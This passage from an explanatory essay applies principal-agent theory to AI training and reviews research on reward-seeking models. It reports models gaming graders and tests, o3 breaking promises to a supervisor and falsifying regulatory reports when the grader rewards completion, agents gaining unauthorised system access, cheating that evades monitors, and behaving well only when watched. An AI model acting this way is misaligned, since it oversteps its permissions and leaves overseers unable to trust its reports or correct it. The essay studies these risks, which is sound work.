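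The revelation principle still holds with coarse features, because the new rules can use the same measurements as the rules they replace. The result about caps holds if the designer can enforce the cap, as with a spending limit. Coupled rewards and the overseer's menu are more vulnerable to agents that can change the measured action without changing the real one. Two such agents can do what they like and make their measurements agree, and the menu would correct only the measurement.

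Reports can't replace a missing feature either. When no monotone reward on the two marks can make a student study, asking the student for a report first doesn't help, because the teacher still has to choose one of those rewards.

Asking students about their abilities doesn't help the teacher choose between rewards unless the students have to prove their claims. In the earlier example, two students needed different weights on the test because one was better at cheating and the other at copying. If the teacher sets the weights according to what each student says, an honest student earns 2 per hour by studying, while a student who claims to be the other type earns 3 by using their own best shortcut. Any bonus for one of the answers that makes one student honest gives the other even more reason to lie.

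### Rewarding the auditor as well as the solver

The overseer in the menu example learns the agent's bias without effort. In practice, checking takes effort, so an overseer also needs a reason to keep doing it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* models this as a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers.

The solver gains *T* from giving a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive but wrong one, and loses *P* if an audit catches it. The auditor earns *C* for catching a misaligned answer, loses *F* for challenging a good one, and pays *K* for every audit. If *T* is smaller than *P* and *K* is smaller than *C*, neither player can settle on always doing the same thing. In the only equilibrium, the solver gives good answers with probability

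(*C* − *K*) / (*C* + *F*)

and the auditor checks with probability *T*/*P*.

With *C* = *F* = 1, *K* = 0.2, *T* = 0.5 and *P* = 2, the solver gives good answers 40% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of answers. Doubling the solver's penalty leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged, because the auditor halves its checking to 12.5%. Increasing the auditor's reward for a catch to 3 raises the share of good answers to 70%. Researchers who study inspection games call this the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments, people inspect less when penalties rise, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

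The designer's preferred outcome, good answers with no checking, is not an equilibrium. Models in training may also circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it. The Princeton paper therefore proposes changing the rewards as training proceeds.

### Searching for rewards during training

The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, as a solver and an auditor. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor then writes one test meant to expose a bug, or declines. The designer values a correct program at 1, a caught error at 0.5, declining to answer at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed error at −1.

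A controller sets the training rewards, which are distinct from these values, by choosing from eight profiles. The profiles differ in such things as how much the solver gets for declining and how much the auditor loses for missing a bug. In each of 80 rounds, the solver trains for 75 steps and then the auditor does the same. The controller measures the resulting value on separate problems and picks the next profile, favouring those that have done well while still trying the others.

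The table gives the share of all outputs that were wrong programs on 200 held-out tasks, with eight attempts at each.

| Training method | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Start of training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, simple right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both trained, default profile throughout | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing profiles | 28.6% |

On 400 contest problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.75% with changing profiles and 84% with right-or-wrong rewards. However, the solver trained with changing profiles declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. It also did worse than the original model by the designer's own values.

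The solver was more likely to decline tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer every held-out task, it failed 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. Simply rewarding caution worked much worse. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining ended up declining 97.5% of the time.

Under the default profile, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of programs by round 46. The researchers explain this by the theory, in which a better solver leaves the auditor less reason to check. But about 60% of the solver's outputs were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor still had many errors to find. The default rewards offer a simpler explanation. The auditor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for declining to test a faulty program. Once it stopped testing, a wrong program earned the solver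 0.1, the same as declining, so the solver had no reason to decline. This supports the broader point that the solver's incentives depend on the auditor's.

It is less clear that searching for good profiles caused the improvement. The controller used every profile between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Varying the rewards may have been enough on its own. A run that picked profiles at random would help settle this, but the reported baselines don't include one. Each method also had only one training run.

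These experiments avoid the problem of coarse features, because running a program against hidden tests comes close to measuring what the designer wants. For other tasks, the researchers suggest sending disputed answers to a judge, such as a person or a debate between models. An unreliable judge weakens deterrence. If it rejects 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, the auditor in the numerical example has to check 42% of answers instead of 25% to keep the solver in equilibrium. The researchers also propose, but have not tested, sending the judge a random share of the answers that the auditor passes, so that the auditor can't hide errors by staying silent.

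## Whether trained models behave like the agent in these models

The formal models describe an agent that picks whichever output earns the most reward. A language model learns its behaviour in training and usually receives no reward once training ends. Whether the formal predictions hold for it depends on what training on a reward produces.

### Does reward become a goal?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, along with whatever internal processing produced them. This procedure doesn't require the model to represent the reward or aim for it. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether trained models will aim for it anyway. *When is reward ever the optimization target* outlines the dispute. One side holds that reward becomes the goal only under conditions too narrow to cover powerful future systems. The writer Gwern holds that reward is the goal for a broad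 range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

To see the sceptics' point, suppose a model earns reward when its programs pass tests that it cannot edit. It might aim to write working code, pass the tests or get a high score. All three aims lead to much the same programs and the same reward, so training does not favour aiming for a high score. Selecting for a result also doesn't guarantee that it becomes a goal. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few have that as their main goal. Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the reward-maximising policy typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which no language model does.

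The sceptics' case is weaker for language models than for agents trained from scratch. A robot trained from scratch has no concept of reward early in training, when its habits form. A language model starts reward training after pretraining on text that discusses graders and tests, so some of its early reasoning may concern how a grader will score it. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, training will strengthen it.

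Behaviour can also look like reward maximisation when nothing inside the model aims at reward. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model never changes, yet the selected answers still exploit the reward model's errors. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues accept that a model can consistently earn high reward without any concept of reward. As long as the evaluation stays the same, the formal models require only that the behaviour earns high reward. A model's aim matters when the evaluation changes. For example, if the tests become editable, a model trying to write working code will carry on as before, while one trying to get a high score may edit them.

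### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. To measure reward-seeking, they changed what models had learned about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly.

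They trained models on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. Each set of about 4,600 documents described what an authority preferred and never how AI models behaved, so that the models had no behaviour to imitate.

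Early trials revealed another problem. A model that learned one authority's preference often inferred that other authorities shared it. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and then uses it, it may only be trying to please the user. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the authorities opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that users prefer loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If the two copies use comprehensions in shares *R*₁ and *R*₂ of their programs, the measure is

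log(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂))

This value is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users, and zero if the swap makes no difference. It would be infinite for an agent that cared only about the grader's score.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. On three other coding evaluations, it worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this to that version's training, which had to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

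### Results for o3 and other models

The main experiment used four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. At each stage, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions of disagreement, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the grader's influence grew over the run relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps in influence between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some other evaluations.

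They also tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then either break the promise or fail the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise and the gap, calculated with the formula above.

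| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

If breaking the promise completes the task, an exact maximiser of the grader's reward would go from breaking it 100% of the time to 0% once it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late version comes much closer to this than the early one. It broke promises at about the same rate, 87%, before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, which pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

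Training that rewards cheating seems to make models more sensitive to the grader in general. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat, swapping the preferences changed the use of comprehensions by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the figures were 15 and 2.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 distinguishes internally between environments where cheating is easy and those where it is not, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

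In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. The o3 and Olmo training runs differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what causes reward-seeking. These results suggest that something like Wang and Huang's λ, the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent, can rise during training and varies between tasks and models.

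### Which habits training spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* similarly hypothesises, based on a toy model, that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

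Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in one attempt out of 10,000, and this works in every environment. Each environment also has a trick that works only there, which the model tries in one attempt out of 100. Over a million attempts, split evenly among the environments, training reinforces the grader reasoning 100 times. It reinforces each local trick 1,000 times if there are ten environments, but only ten times if there are 1,000. The grader reasoning and each trick are reinforced equally often at 100 environments, or at 1,000 if the grader reasoning starts out ten times rarer. However, trying to do what the user wants also works in many environments, so training on a wider variety of them could favour that habit too.

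What a model learns also depends on its habits before training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which habits that are already common gain the most from training. Suppose a model fails at a task 90% of the time, solves it honestly 9% of the time and cheats successfully 1% of the time. Both kinds of success earn a reward of 1. In the simplest kind of training, the model has an internal score for each strategy, which changes in proportion to how often the model uses the strategy and how far its reward exceeds the average. By the time failures have fallen to 0.8%, the model is honest 98.8% of the time and cheats 0.4% of the time. If cheating had started at 9% and honesty at 1%, the same reward would have produced a model that nearly always cheats.

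Honesty and cheating are equally good for an exact maximiser here, so the theory can't predict which one training will produce. The formula for the best response under a KL penalty doesn't predict the result either, because it keeps the ratio of honesty to cheating at 9 to 1, while this kind of training raises it to about 270 to 1.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios. The table gives some of the results.

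| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Two models from the same company differ almost eightfold in how often they cheat, and some of the most capable models cheat least. We would not expect this if every trained model took the highest-scoring route it could find, because capable models would then cheat often whenever it raised their score. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat than earlier ones. This change is recent. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR had found more cheating in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

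Cheating rates may be low because training removed the habit or because the model behaves well only when someone seems to be checking. OpenAI warns that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. The late version of o3 would have looked fairly trustworthy in a test where it expected the grader to reward honesty. Low rates of cheating don't refute Wang and Huang's claim that reward hacking is inevitable, because that claim mainly concerns neglected qualities.

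Incidents outside these tests fit the idea of an agent that ignores whatever its objective leaves out. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to two alignment problems, one being a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

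### Levers other than the reward

Højmark and colleagues describe 2025 research, including work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave on unrelated prompts. A pure reward maximiser would have no reason to misbehave where it earned no reward. But if cheating during training strengthens a general disposition to ignore what people want, it will affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

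Inoculation prompting can reduce this spread. During training, the developer tells the model in the prompt that the shortcut is acceptable, or even asks for it. The model still takes the shortcut and earns the reward, but it is now following instructions, so training reinforces disobedience less. The developer then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In the linear pay model, a designer normally tries to change the measure *g* to fit the true value *f*, whereas inoculation changes *f* to fit *g* during training. Højmark and colleagues consider it a partial remedy and cite later work in which models still generalised badly.

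A theory in which behaviour depends only on the reward, the features and the agent's abilities can't explain this effect, because the instruction changes none of the three.

Developers can also change where in the model learning happens. They usually respond to cheating by having a monitor flag it and subtract points, like the detector in the classroom example, but this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose a method called GRAFT. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only a separate set of parameters, which the developer later deletes. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including some that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

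Unlike training, promising a reward in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62). A policy that allocated more resources, such as a stronger model or more computation, to harder tasks raised success on the hardest group from 60% to 100%, but cost 4.8 times as much. At that price, the extra resources lower the cost per success only if the cheaper setting succeeds less than about 21% of the time.

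The reward still matters, but these results mean that it alone doesn't determine what a model learns. The designer of the coding test, for instance, could influence what the model learns by changing its habits before training or its instructions during training, without finding a new feature to reward. If the intended program didn't already score highest, neither change would make it do so, and stronger training could therefore still undo the benefit.

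### Agents more capable than their principals

Economists usually study principals who understand the job at least as well as their agents. The 2020 post *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, co-written by Tom Davidson, examines whether the economists' results apply to AI systems far more capable than people.

It began with a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems pursue measurable proxies and gradually gain influence at people's expense. Hanson thought this implied enormous agency rents, which are what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to make it do the job, such as the extra 20 the freelancer earned. He argued that anyone who expects AI to differ so radically from the cases economists have studied should explain why.

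Christiano replied that rents of ordinary size would be enough to cause harm. AI systems could accumulate them over time, and the harm would come later if those systems competed or fought with people. Principal-agent models can estimate how much rent an agent extracts from a job, but not what it will do with that rent.

Even ordinary rents depend on the details of the principal-agent model. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that they disappear in a standard model where the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the post's claim that some rent was inevitable was then withdrawn. Reward points give an AI model nothing to accumulate, although the post suggests that spare computing power could serve as a rent.

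The post also considered accidents, in which an AI system takes a catastrophic action that its principal did not know was possible. Most principal-agent models exclude such accidents by assuming that the principal knows every available action. The economist Daniel Garrett told the authors that a model of one would be easy to write. For example, someone might reward an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide without realising that it could do so through a chemical reaction that kills everyone. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to such models because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions. The authors found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and they stressed that small changes in assumptions often change the results in this field.

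Hanson answered that people can make the same complaint about any theory, and that simple models such as supply and demand can still be useful. Employers often don't know what their employees can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this ignorance if it explained many real failures.

Later work partly supports Hanson. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes and the 2026 model of consequentialist objectives both cover designers who can't specify everything that matters, and their conclusions aren't obvious from the assumptions. But those conclusions depend heavily on how far an omitted attribute can fall and how rare safe outcomes are. Neither quantity follows from the theory, which supports the post's caution.

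Commenters also disagreed about enforcement. Stuart Armstrong had objected that principal-agent models assume institutions can enforce contracts, but very capable AI systems might evade enforcement. The post replied that people would soon stop using AI systems that broke their contracts. One commenter doubted this, since people might notice too late or find the systems too profitable to give up. Another argued that no court is needed, because the "contract" is the motivation designers build into the system. The evidence on reward-seeking weakens that argument, because designers choose the reward but can only influence the motivation.

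*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* is more optimistic about the theory's reach, arguing that it applies wherever agents have information their supervisor lacks and goals that conflict with the supervisor's. It finds both conditions in systems of language models, where a supervisor may not see the models' context or reasoning. Both conditions can hold however capable the agent is. But the remedies still require a principal who can verify something about the agent's work, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.

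### Which predictions need an exact maximiser

Consider again the class in which an hour of studying adds 1 to each mark, while an hour split between cheating and copying adds 1.5. An exact maximiser never studies. Now suppose that an AI model starts with a habit of studying and prefers it to the shortcuts by 99 to 1. If training maximises the grade minus a KL penalty of strength λ, the odds of studying under equal weights become

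99 × exp(−0.5/λ) to 1

The odds are still 60 to 1 when λ is 1, and become even only when λ falls to about 0.11. A model with good habits can therefore keep producing an inelicitable output for a long time. But under any weighting of the two marks, stronger optimisation makes studying less likely relative to the shortcuts. This prediction assumes only a tendency towards higher reward.

The table sorts some of the other predictions in the same way.

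| Prediction | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Agents neglect useful qualities that the evaluation leaves out | Tend towards higher reward |
| Optimising a flawed reward model eventually lowers the true reward | Tend towards higher reward; choosing the best of many samples is enough |
| Every omitted attribute ends at its floor | Get as close as possible to the highest proxy score |
| Multiplying the reward by a positive number changes nothing | Maximise exactly, with no KL penalty |
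| Keeping only what several outputs share adds nothing if the model has no limits | Maximise exactly, without random errors |
| Penalties for misaligned answers change how often the auditor checks, not how often the solver misbehaves | Both agents must respond exactly to each other's incentives |

Skalse and colleagues show that almost every simplified reward is hackable. They assume nothing about the agent, because they only compare how two rewards rank policies.

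Claims that a reward can elicit an output are more fragile than claims that it can't, because the agent has to find that output and prefer it to close alternatives. For example, a student's slight habit of copying could defeat a grading scheme that favours studying over copying by only a small margin.

Bergemann and colleagues' mechanisms require the most of an agent, which must work out how its report will affect its reward and choose accordingly. A model that has only learned good habits would not respond to a new menu of rewards until a developer trained it on that menu. A strongly reward-seeking model might respond at once, but in the late version of o3, the same sensitivity to the grader made the model's honesty depend on whether the grader seemed to reward honesty.
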